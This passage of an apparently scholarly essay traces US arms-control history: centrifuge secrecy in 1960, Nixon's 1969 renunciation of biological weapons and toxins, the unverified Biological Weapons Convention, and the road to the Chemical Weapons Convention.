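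The suppliers then did not meet from 1978 to 1991, mainly because they could not settle the dispute with France. Stewart argues that the group was incomplete until it met again, and that the delay did harm. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods for its nuclear programme, but without a working forum, arranging even piecemeal controls took several years. The members closed the largest gaps in the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

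### The gas centrifuge

Controls on reactors and plutonium cover only one route to a bomb. The other is to enrich uranium, which means greatly raising its share of uranium-235, the scarce type of uranium atom that weapons need. In the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium mainly by gaseous diffusion (an industrial process unrelated to the spread of technology), which required huge plants and enormous amounts of electricity. It also tried gas centrifuges, which spin fast to separate lighter from heavier atoms, but the early models kept breaking down. German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union after the war solved many of these problems.

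In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran a government nuclear laboratory, compared gas centrifuges with gaseous diffusion for the US Atomic Energy Commission. A small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, while a gaseous diffusion plant needed hundreds or even thousands. The centrifuge plant could fit into a modest building and would be hard to detect, particularly in an industrial country. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports these findings. The same month, a commission memo, *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (1960), warned that 20 to 30 foreign countries might soon be able to muster the money, power and skills for a production plant.

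The centrifuge therefore made a programme cheaper and less likely to be caught. Building a bomb was still hard, because a country would have to make many centrifuges work together, and Union Carbide knew of nobody who had connected even two. Commission staff thought the centrifuge only "slightly more attractive" than producing plutonium in a reactor.

In 1954 the United States stopped a firm in occupied West Germany from selling three simple centrifuges to Brazil, but Brazil got them a few years later. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, describes a more ambitious attempt in 1960, when American officials asked West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to put their latest centrifuge work under secrecy rules and export controls.

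The request was awkward because West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear research would look like a breach of that promise. Companies in both countries also wanted to develop the technology openly, to make fuel for civilian reactors. Much of the German research had already been published, and the Soviets obviously knew the secret. John McCone, the commission's chairman, told Congress that it "isn't the Soviets we're worried about" and named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina. He admitted that control might be almost impossible, because a country such as Switzerland could develop the machine if it chose, but he thought it was "worth trying".

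To the Americans' surprise, the Germans were receptive. Somebody leaked the talks to a trade magazine within weeks, which infuriated the Germans, but they still classified their work that October. The Dutch followed in early 1961. Britain had already classified its work.

The 1960 campaign is the clearest case of diffusion changing American nuclear policy. Officials expected cost and complexity to fall, privately gave this as their reason, and acted before other countries could benefit. But the result was that a group of allies denied the technology to others. The Soviet Union took no part and, unknown to the Americans, had already passed centrifuge technology to China.

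Union Carbide's revised 1964 study estimated that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant on its own, but five if it had some knowledge of American work. A moderately industrial country would need about nine years on its own, or seven with that knowledge. On these estimates, keeping the American research secret would delay a determined state by roughly two or three years. Secrecy might hinder a poorer country more, since Union Carbide thought such a country could not develop centrifuges at all without foreign help.

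The secrecy lasted longer than that, even though development continued. By 1969 the British, Dutch and Germans were combining their work to enrich uranium on an industrial scale. Washington was moderately supportive and considered the project compatible with the treaty, according to the National Security Archive's *History of Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy Detailed in New Collection*. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from the project's Dutch plant. Pakistan still had to buy a lot of equipment, and Khan's network got much of it from foreign companies by ordering dual-use goods that the suppliers' guidelines did not cover. The network later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

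The theft succeeded partly because the United States, then the leading power, had other priorities. It needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, explained that the United States still objected to the Pakistani programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The centrifuge was still difficult to copy when it spread to Pakistan, through one well-placed man and willing sellers, while the United States was distracted. A denial policy can also fail because the technology has become too easy to copy.

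### The arsenals kept growing

The Gilpatric Committee had thought other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the arms race continued, so it proposed that both superpowers stop making weapons material and cut their long-range forces by about 30 per cent. The superpowers did neither in the years that followed. By 1972, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, each had more than enough weapons to absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. The agreement they signed that year, SALT I, tried to freeze the competition in long-range weapons but left these arsenals in place.

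Most other countries still went without nuclear weapons. More than 30 states have explored getting them, and nine have them today, according to *Durable institution under fire*, an article on the treaty's future. So two bitter rivals could agree to deny the weapons to others, and do it fairly well, without giving up their own or trusting each other much.

The same article suggests that this success may have depended on there being only two superpowers. Each could pressure its own side and had to watch only one rival for cheating. In her review of Coe and Vaynman, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Their model was built for two superpowers and does not answer her question.

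## Biological weapons: the United States gives up its programme

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the United States keep its nuclear arsenal. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons altogether and asked for nothing in return. The United States was the leading power overall, but nobody in Washington knew whether it led in biological weapons, because American intelligence had almost no information about the Soviet programme.

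### Fort Detrick and its critics

The US Army researched biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland, tested them in Utah and produced them at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. It had developed some to kill people, some to make them temporarily ill and some to destroy crops, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The lethal weapons were meant to deter a biological attack by threatening one in return.

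The programme was small. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon at a White House meeting that the stockpiles came to pounds rather than tons (minutes reprinted in Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*). Agents and delivery systems cost about $7 million a year. Meselson told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in its weapons, because commanders like to know what a weapon will do before they plan a mission with it.

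After his visit in 1963, Meselson began writing papers urging the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to take up his argument against introducing a very cheap strategic weapon. He recalls that the agency's director passed the question to the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who was too busy and passed it back. This is supported by the agency's deputy director, Fisher, who wrote in the spring of 1966, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, that the agency had been studying these weapons since November 1963 at Bundy's request. Meselson also remembers that nobody except himself and "a few pals" was working on the problem, but Fisher's memo shows that the State and Defense departments had their own studies under way.

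The intelligence agencies had also assessed the danger of spread. In an estimate of 21 October 1964, five days after China's first nuclear test, they concluded that any reasonably modern state, and many poorer ones, faced "few obstacles" to getting at least some chemical or biological weapons. The basic knowledge was public and the costs were fairly small. Yet they saw no trend towards more countries having them. One reason was that a country with such weapons would be wise to protect its own people against them, which could be almost prohibitively expensive. Another was that nearly everyone found the weapons abhorrent. The agencies did think spread could snowball if one country's programme frightened its neighbours.

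By 1966 Fisher's agency was more worried. It saw possible signs of a "dangerous trend" in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, and complained that neither the State Department nor the Pentagon had given proliferation enough weight. It assumed that the spread of lethal chemical and biological weapons to new countries was against the American interest, a view much like Meselson's.

But Fisher proposed a policy of denial. The United States would refuse to help other countries get the weapons and would publish as little as possible about its own, while continuing to share information with Britain, Canada, Australia and France. It would wait for a nuclear nonproliferation treaty before seeking a similar agreement on these weapons, and would agree to eliminate them only when it could verify that others had done so. So in 1966 the officials most concerned about diffusion did not conclude that the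 United States should give up its own weapons.

### The review of 1969

The pressure for a new policy came mostly from accidents with chemical weapons. In March 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died near the Army's test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. The public then learned of a plan to carry old chemical weapons across the country and dump them in the Atlantic, and in July 1969 a leak on Okinawa revealed that the United States was storing nerve gas there. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had already brought protests at home and abroad. In the thesis *The Ban on Biological Weapons*, Ramsden (1971), an Army major, credits critics in Congress with forcing the review. In August 1969 the Senate voted 91–0 to restrict the testing, transport and storage of chemical and biological agents.

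Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, had asked in April for an immediate review, according to *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 28 May the White House ordered one in National Security Study Memorandum 59. In July Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone, so the administration also had to decide how to respond.

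Meselson had a direct route to the White House through Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a friend from Harvard. He says he first gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and that Kissinger told him the book had got the president interested in biological weapons. The novel came out in May 1969, after Laird had asked for the review, so it cannot have prompted his request. Some details of Meselson's late recollections are wrong. For example, he remembers a senator asking him about a missile-defence proposal by President Reagan, but according to the transcript of his Senate testimony, the exchange took place in April 1969, when Nixon was president.

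In October the staff of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, summarised the study's findings. They called biological weapons "relatively inexpensive" and thought that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents, but they knew of no country that considered the weapons important to its security. They argued against keeping the weapons mainly on grounds of usefulness: the effects were hard to predict or control, an attack might go unnoticed for days, and germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They also judged that keeping a full capability would do "unacceptable" political damage and bring no military advantage to make up for it.

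Officials from the main departments discussed the study on 30 October. The minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that Kissinger asked whether countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones. Everyone agreed that they could, and the discussion moved on. Kissinger also asked why the United States would need germ weapons if it was already using nuclear ones. Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, answered that it would depend on how much destruction one wanted. He also warned that if a strict nuclear agreement were ever reached, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it.

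Only the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the full programme, and they did not argue for it very hard. When the National Security Council met on 18 November, Wheeler first defended the stockpile and then said the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones. Laird said that biological warfare "does not have a deterrent quality". He wanted the government to treat biological and chemical weapons separately, and complained that people who opposed biological weapons tended to oppose chemical ones too.

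On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. He kept the chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He also endorsed the principles of the British draft treaty.

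### The toxin decision

The announcement left open what to do about toxins. Unlike germs, these poisons do not multiply in the body, and chemists can in principle make some of them without a living organism. On 31 December Kissinger used *National Security Study Memorandum 85* to order a separate study. One of his staff had already told him that the toxin programme was small and produced only enough for research.

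The study offered three choices. The United States could keep developing and stockpiling toxins, keep only those that chemists could make without bacteria, or limit itself to defensive research. Meselson remembers the same three as boxes on the form Nixon had to mark. He says Kissinger recommended the second, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with Laird, and that Nixon instead gave up toxins however they were made. Nixon announced this on 14 February 1970.

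Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger called "What Policy for Toxins?". It covered military matters such as the weight of artillery shells, but by Meselson's account the section on the president's authority and credibility decided the matter. In that section he borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" The dates fit, since the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists both a *Post* editorial of 9 January 1970 and a paper of that title from the same month. But the claim about Nixon's motive is based on Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him.

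The official explanation was a little different. The White House, as Ramsden quotes it, said that making toxins in quantity would require plants much like those for germs, so outsiders would struggle to tell which the United States was making. This is also an argument about credibility, because a country that kept such plants would have trouble proving it had given up germ weapons. Neither explanation depends on toxins being cheap or likely to spread to other countries.

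### How much did the fear of spread matter?

Before the council met in November 1969, Kissinger sent Nixon a top-secret paper on the decisions to be made. He told Nixon that he needed to read only this paper and his own talking points. The paper lists several arguments against keeping biological weapons: nuclear weapons already deterred a germ attack, the effects were uncertain, and using the weapons first could lead to escalation and would be considered illegal by most countries. The list does not include the danger that an American programme might encourage other countries to make the weapons or teach them how. The minutes of the meeting do not record anyone raising this danger either, though they are brief.

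A government that feared cheap weapons might have good reason not to say so in public. Meselson thinks press articles warning about biological weapons may do more harm than good, because they can give somebody the idea. But the risk of publicity can't explain why Kissinger left the argument out of a secret paper for the president.

Everyone may have taken the point for granted. The officials who met in October agreed at once that countries could get biological weapons before nuclear ones, and Kissinger had presumably heard Meselson's argument many times. But they believed much the same about chemical weapons, which the 1964 estimate had also described as cheap and easy to get, and Nixon kept those. The generals wanted chemical weapons and had little use for biological ones. Usefulness therefore explains the choice better than how easily each type of weapon might spread to other countries.

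The earlier inequality, h(n_d − n_r) > G + E, shows why the United States could prefer to stop without fearing the weapon's spread. The council's staff saw political drawbacks and no military advantage in a full programme, so in their view G, the gain from developing the weapon, was negative. E, the cost of enforcing restraint, was close to zero because Nixon was not trying to enforce anything on anyone else. G + E was therefore negative, so the United States was better off stopping even if that prevented no other country from getting the weapon.

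American diplomats made similar arguments. James Leonard, who represented the United States at the disarmament talks in Geneva, argued in 1970 that one country could sensibly give up biological weapons even if another kept them. At the October meeting, a State Department official pointed out that once the United States had limited itself, it could support a treaty for whatever it might gain from it.

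Ramsden came to a similar conclusion in 1971 without access to the secret papers. He found "no direct evidence" of proliferation's part in the review, and thought the problems of using the weapons had decided the matter. He considered protest necessary for the review to happen, but not enough to explain its result, since most critics were complaining about chemical weapons. He thought the government had saved little money, because it was already spending so little on biological weapons.

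The wish for a diplomatic success probably had more influence on the timing and presentation. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, had warned Kissinger that his delegation would struggle if the government still had no position. At the council meeting, Nixon asked for a positive statement that would show "the right leadership". Talks with Moscow on limiting long-range nuclear weapons opened the same month, and an official later told reporters that the decision might improve the atmosphere at the talks. Supporting a ban on biological weapons alone also gave Washington an answer to the Soviet proposal, which would have banned chemical weapons as well.

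Diffusion had more to do with the treaty that followed. In April 1970 Leonard told the Geneva conference that several states could already cause mass casualties with biological weapons and that many more could acquire the means. He gave this as a reason to ban them promptly. A former Pentagon official had made the same case to Congress while the review was finishing, adding that if small countries acquired the weapons, the United States would lose some of the advantage it had from its nuclear and conventional forces. This is Meselson's argument, and it is a good reason to want other countries to give up the weapons, but Nixon had already given up America's own by the time Leonard spoke.

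### A treaty without inspectors

For almost two years the Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. In March 1971 it accepted a ban on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975.

The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the three other permanent members can each block action. American officials had foreseen the difficulty of detecting cheating. Vannoy told the October 1969 meeting that the United States had "zero capability" to find a production plant without inspections on the ground. Less than three weeks later, Kissinger told Nixon that the British draft did not provide for on-site verification and that nobody in the government wanted to accept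 it as it stood.

They went ahead partly because the United States had already decided to give up the weapons. An official at the October meeting said verification would matter less if the United States limited itself to research anyway. A state that gives up a useful weapon in return for a rival's promise loses a great deal if the rival cheats, but the United States thought its biological weapons were nearly useless, and it still had its nuclear forces.

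The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that hid much of the work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson for years found this plausible. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that year, and they later showed that the anthrax had come through the air from the military site.

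The American example did not restrain the Soviet Union, the main rival and the country best able to build a large programme. Nixon had said that US intelligence agencies would keep watch and protect the country from surprise, but they missed the scale of the Soviet work for years. The Soviet programme also created a new danger of diffusion. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people with experience of making biological weapons were short of money, and the United States paid some of them to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

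Meselson still thinks a treaty without verification is worth having. He repeats an argument from a former Soviet negotiator, who imagined a committee deciding whether to start a secret programme. Everyone is in favour until somebody from the foreign ministry asks what will happen if the other side finds out. That worry may well have discouraged some governments, but the Soviet Union ran a secret programme anyway.

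From 1995 members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to sites. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Meselson, who had been part of an American delegation to the talks, blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says assumed, without asking its members, that they would object to visits. As evidence, he cites a lunch after the American withdrawal at which Roy Vagelos, whom he describes as Merck's chief executive, said that his company would welcome verification. But Vagelos had retired from that job in 1994, so the story is weak evidence of what drug companies wanted in 2001. Meselson himself would support a protocol only if it created more security than insecurity, since one that was easy to evade might encourage people to try.

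### Were biological weapons really cheap?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that biological weapons were much harder to make than their price suggested. She attributes this to tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A newcomer with the right equipment and published papers may still fail, because the people who made the process work knew things that the papers left out. She adds that such knowledge usually belongs to a team, so a programme also needs stable staff and managers who let specialists work together.

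Her evidence comes from well-funded programmes. When Soviet officials moved the production of one weapon to a new site in Kazakhstan, they sent written instructions and experienced staff, but the new team still needed years to get production working. Iraq spent heavily and got rather poor results. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and apparently hurt nobody with them.

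Officials could already see some of this in 1969. At the October meeting, a State Department official asked whether ordinary drug factories could make biological weapons. Vannoy said that they could not, at least in peacetime, and that packaging and delivering the agents would be as hard as producing them. Participants were also told that the United States itself would need two to three years to restart production from nothing. The 1964 estimate had similarly distinguished between a "token" capability, enough for one or two attacks, which almost any partly industrialised country could easily get, and a "meaningful operational" one, which no country seemed determined to build.

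Commenting on that estimate fifty years later, Mauroni doubts that wider access to knowledge and industry has increased the threat, because so few states or groups have developed the weapons. But most governments may not want them, and the treaty may have deterred some that did, so the small number does not by itself prove that the weapons are difficult to make. Aum Shinrikyo's failure is better evidence of difficulty, because the group wanted the weapons and had the money, though it was only one group and was badly run.

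If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, Meselson's premise needs correcting. Biological weapons were cheap but required considerable skill and organisation, so they were much harder to acquire than the colonel at Fort Detrick supposed. The number of countries that would have the weapon if the United States kept developing it (n_d) was therefore probably lower than Meselson feared. That makes preventing spread a weaker reason for the 1969 decision, which adds to the evidence from the private papers that other reasons were enough.

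Ending the programme may still have helped limit spread. An active programme trains people, who can take tacit knowledge that documents cannot convey to another country. By closing its programme, the United States stopped training them. Even without inspectors, the treaty may also make cheating harder, because violators have to work in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that secrecy damages a programme by keeping specialists apart and making it harder for them to learn from each other.

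Lack of skill may not remain a barrier. Meselson expected the weapons to become cheap once pioneers had developed them, and he may have been wrong mainly about how long that would take. If better laboratory tools or AI assistance with biology gave beginners the skill that Soviet teams needed years to pass on, skill would be much less of an obstacle for anyone who could afford the materials and equipment.

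## Chemical weapons: from modernisation to a global ban

When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, he kept chemical weapons. The United States later started making new ones, then in 1997 joined a treaty that bans them for everyone. It was the leading power overall during this whole period, but its officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical warfare.

### Why Nixon kept them

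Chemical weapons had a use in a European war that biological weapons did not. Soldiers who expect gas have to wear masks and heavy protective clothing, which slow them down and put them at a disadvantage if the other side doesn't have to wear them. In the October 1969 summary for the National Security Council, the staff explained that American forces could impose the same burden on the attacker by replying with gas. The staff named the Soviet Union as the only chemical threat to the United States at the time.

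The same paper gave the opposing case, that nuclear weapons might be enough to deter a chemical attack, and that the threat to use them might be more believable if the United States had no gas to reply with. Nixon chose to keep the gas. His directive, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), said the programme was to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It repeated an existing promise not to use lethal chemicals first and extended it to chemicals that only incapacitate people, but exempted the tear gas and herbicides in use in Vietnam.

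The promise not to use gas first gave up little, because the staff had estimated that preparing to do so could cost eight to ten times what the country was spending. Nixon also asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons but lets countries own them. The United States ratified it only in 1975, after President Ford had renounced most first use of herbicides in war, and it reserved the right to retaliate.

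### New weapons and an offer to ban them

The United States made no chemical weapons for 18 years after 1969. The Pentagon wanted to wait for binary weapons, which would be safer to store and move than the old stock. A binary shell or bomb keeps two less dangerous chemicals apart until it is on its way to the target, then mixes them to form nerve agent.

Congress was reluctant to pay for new chemical weapons. In 1983 the vice-president, George H. W. Bush, broke two tied Senate votes in their favour. In 1985 Congress approved the programme with conditions but held back $21.7 million for artillery shells, according to *U.S. Chemical Weapons Are Needed to Deter Moscow's Poison Arsenal* (Hamm, 1986). It also ordered the Army to destroy the old weapons. Production began in December 1987, two months after the White House (1987) said that the country needed a modern stockpile until it could get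 a verifiable global ban.

Supporters presented the new shells as a way to bargain with Moscow. In *The Moral High Ground of Chemical Weapons Has Been a Loser* (1986), the Association of the United States Army argued that the Soviets had little incentive to give up their "enormous superiority" unless America rebuilt its own arsenal.

The administration was already offering a ban. On 18 April 1984 Bush took a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva that would forbid anyone to make, acquire, keep or transfer chemical weapons. According to the United Nations record, he called verification the great obstacle to such a ban. To address this, the draft would let inspectors into suspect sites at short notice. Moscow dismissed it at once, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology, and that July the Soviet negotiator complained of "major and hopeless tangles" (NZPA-Reuter's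 *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes*). The draft is weak evidence that the Reagan administration was ready to disarm, because offering a treaty that the other side would probably refuse committed Washington to very little.

In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections at short notice. By November 1988, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (1988), the American draft was still the basis for the talks and the Soviets had become more constructive.

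### Iraq and its suppliers

Iraq began using gas against Iran in the early 1980s, mainly to stop mass attacks by a larger army, and later used it on its own Kurdish population. Iraq made about 130,000 chemical munitions and used more than 101,000 of them, according to *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi's (2021) dissertation on the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

Foreign companies supplied many of the ingredients. Spring (1991), in *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms*, mentions a Phillips Petroleum plant in Belgium that sold Iraq thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. After UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that Iraq was using gas, Australia proposed that exporting countries coordinate their controls. The countries first met in Brussels in June 1985 and became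 known as the Australia Group.

The group has no treaty. Its members agree on a list of chemicals and equipment, and each decides through its own licensing system what its companies may sell. By 1991 it had 20 members, nearly all of them Western. Enforcement was uneven, and Spring cites a report that Britain, a member, sold Iraq the chemical-weapon ingredients thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride in 1988 and 1989.

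For the United States this was denial, since it was working to keep chemical weapons from others while preparing to make more itself. In January 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed joint denial through an interim agreement to stop chemical weapons from spreading, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to do for nuclear weapons. The United States rejected this the next month and continued to insist on a full ban with inspections.

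### From 5,000 tonnes to none

In 1988, American officials began to warn loudly about the spread of chemical weapons. The director of the CIA and his deputy called them a "poor man's atomic bomb", and Bush used the phrase shortly before he became president. Officials said as many as two dozen countries had chemical or biological weapons or were trying to get them.

At first, this fear gave Washington a reason to keep some chemical weapons. In September 1989, Bush told the United Nations that the United States would destroy nearly all its stockpile under a treaty but give up the rest only "once all nations capable of building chemical weapons" had signed.

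On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by 2002. The United States then acknowledged having about 25,000 tonnes and the Soviet Union 50,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, withdrew requests for $74.3 million to make binary shells and $66.7 million for the Bigeye binary bomb. A Department of Defense paper from about that time shows that senior commanders still wanted the bomb very much, but Congress had twice refused to pay for production. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Army's M687 Binary Program* that the Army was also struggling to buy enough thionyl chloride for the shells, the ingredient that Britain had reportedly sold to Iraq.

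The two governments never brought the 1990 agreement into force. Iraq invaded Kuwait two months after they signed it, and early in 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out. Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the coalition. In March the White House (1991) announced wider export controls, citing Saddam Hussein's use of gas as one reason. The number of restricted chemicals rose from 11 to 50.

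*Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush, 1991), issued on 13 May, went much further. The United States would give up using chemical weapons for any reason, "including retaliation", and would destroy its whole stockpile within ten years. Both promises would take effect only when the treaty came into force, although Spring, who opposed the decision, called it unilateral. Bush was no longer waiting for every capable country to join, and he would ask members not to trade in weapons-related materials with countries that stayed out. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, and countries began signing it in January 1993.

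| Date | Step | Kind of policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Promise not to use gas first | Limit on use; the US keeps its weapons |
| 1984 | American draft treaty | Joint renunciation, proposed |
| 1985 | Australia Group | Denial |
| 1986 | Soviet proposal to stop spread | Joint denial, which the US refuses |
| 1987 | Binary production | Further development |
| 1990 | US–Soviet agreement | Mutual restraint, with 5,000 tonnes left to each |
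| March 1991 | Wider export controls | Denial |
| May 1991–1997 | Bush's pledge, the convention and US ratification | Joint renunciation, with trade limits on outsiders |

### What changed Washington's mind?

Bush said in his May statement that the Gulf War had shown what "unscrupulous regimes" could do with gas. This supports the diffusion explanation, although American intelligence had already called gas cheap and easy to get in 1964, almost fifty years after mustard gas was first used in war. More countries had since built the fertiliser, pesticide and petrochemical industries that Foreign Policy In Focus, a think tank, describes as sufficient for making chemical weapons. The larger change was that Iraq had used gas on a huge scale and other governments seemed to want it. In terms of the earlier inequality, Washington had raised its estimates of h, the harm from each new holder, and n_d,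 the number of holders to expect without restraint.

The end of the Cold War lowered G, what the United States gained by keeping the weapon. In 1969 the staff had justified a chemical arsenal by the danger of a Soviet attack in Europe. By May 1991 Moscow had agreed to deep cuts and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved its military command. The drop in G explains the 1990 agreement better than diffusion does, because the agreement was with Moscow and came before the crisis over Kuwait.

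Conventional superiority better explains the last step, from 5,000 tonnes to none. The coalition had just beaten a country with a large chemical arsenal without using gas. In 1994 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Shalikashvili, told Congress that the United States would answer a chemical attack with overwhelming conventional force. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, describes a policy of "calculated ambiguity", under which Washington promised a devastating response and deliberately did not say whether it would be nuclear. With either threat, the United States no longer needed chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack.

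The age of the stockpile mattered less. Congress had already ordered the destruction of the old weapons, so the United States gave up little by promising to destroy them. But Bush also cancelled the binary weapons meant to replace them, which the stockpile's age can't explain.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that military usefulness cannot account for how rarely armies have used gas since 1918. His explanation is moral and historical. Governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to fire shells filled with poison gas, before anyone had a workable one. The belief that civilised countries do not use gas survived the First World War, even though both sides used it. After the war, governments had to justify using gas in a way that they did not have to justify using high explosives.

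This taboo cannot explain the timing by itself, since Nixon kept his chemical weapons despite it and Reagan made new ones. But it probably made the weapons less attractive all along, and it helps explain the tied Senate votes and the allies' dislike of storing gas on their territory. Some of the public support for the taboo may be shallow. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, a study of public opinion, argues that some people privately favour using such weapons but do not say so because they fear disapproval. A taboo can still restrain governments if people follow it for that reason.

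Opponents of the convention also worried about Iraq and North Korea, but they did not want a ban that applied equally to all countries. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* urged the Senate to demand a new treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would deny chemical weapons to other countries while letting the United States keep a stockpile. Few other countries were likely to agree to such a treaty. At a conference in Paris in 1989, Arab governments had already objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear weapons.

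A combination of causes is probably the best explanation. The end of the Soviet threat and the victory in Kuwait made gas nearly useless to the United States, while fear that chemical weapons would spread explains why Bush wanted a worldwide ban with inspections rather than simply letting the American arsenal decay. He said he hoped his pledge would "spur other nations" to make the same commitment, but this was a public statement meant to win support for a treaty. He also had a "deep and abiding personal interest" in the treaty, as he put it in *Statement on Completion of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bush, 1993).

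### Do countries use gas as a substitute for the bomb?

If chemical weapons are a poor man's atomic bomb, nuclear powers should find them easy to give up and other countries should find it hard. Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested this idea using data on which countries pursued or possessed each type of weapon in each year from 1945 to 2000. They counted 33 countries that had pursued chemical weapons and 31 that had possessed them. They estimated how possessing or pursuing one type of weapon changed a country's chance of starting to pursue another.

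Countries tended to pursue nuclear and chemical weapons at the same time. In a given year, a country pursuing nuclear weapons was about eight times as likely as others to start pursuing chemical ones, or about five times as likely after controlling for factors such as wealth, alliances and domestic unrest. But a country that already had nuclear weapons had almost no chance of starting a chemical programme. Horowitz and Narang concluded that nuclear weapons largely satisfy the demand for the other types.

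Poor Toulabi found a serious problem with this conclusion. In their data, every country that got nuclear weapons already had chemical weapons, so none could start pursuing chemical weapons afterwards. The near-zero figure therefore does not show whether getting nuclear weapons reduced any country's interest in chemical ones. The United States kept both types for more than forty years.

Poor Toulabi also rechecked the list of countries and found only 17 that had pursued chemical weapons and 18 that had possessed them between 1946 and 2010. Many of the other countries on the list were developing countries that the US government had accused on thin evidence. *The myth of the "poor man's atomic bomb"* (Poor Toulabi, 2023) argues that this happened partly because analysts expected chemical weapons to spread and so believed the accusations. In the corrected data, neither possessing nor pursuing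 nuclear weapons had a statistically significant effect on whether a country began to pursue chemical ones. Pursuing chemical weapons still made a country about six times as likely to start pursuing nuclear ones, or about four times as likely when the other factors were included. These estimates depend on very few cases. In the original data, only six countries had pursued both weapons at once.

The US government probably overestimated how far chemical weapons had spread. The inflated figures may still have influenced Bush, because he had to rely on what his officials told him.

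### Inspecting an ordinary industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses, so the convention bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for a forbidden purpose, rather than banning the chemicals themselves. A factory may make phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, to produce plastics, as long as the quantity makes sense for that use.

To check compliance, the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The first covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. The second includes thiodiglycol and other ingredients that industry uses in fairly small amounts. The third includes phosgene, thionyl chloride and other chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Companies that handle more than a set amount must tell their government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW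 inspectors visit plants, compare the equipment and records with what the government declared, and may take samples. They also watch member states destroy their chemical weapons.

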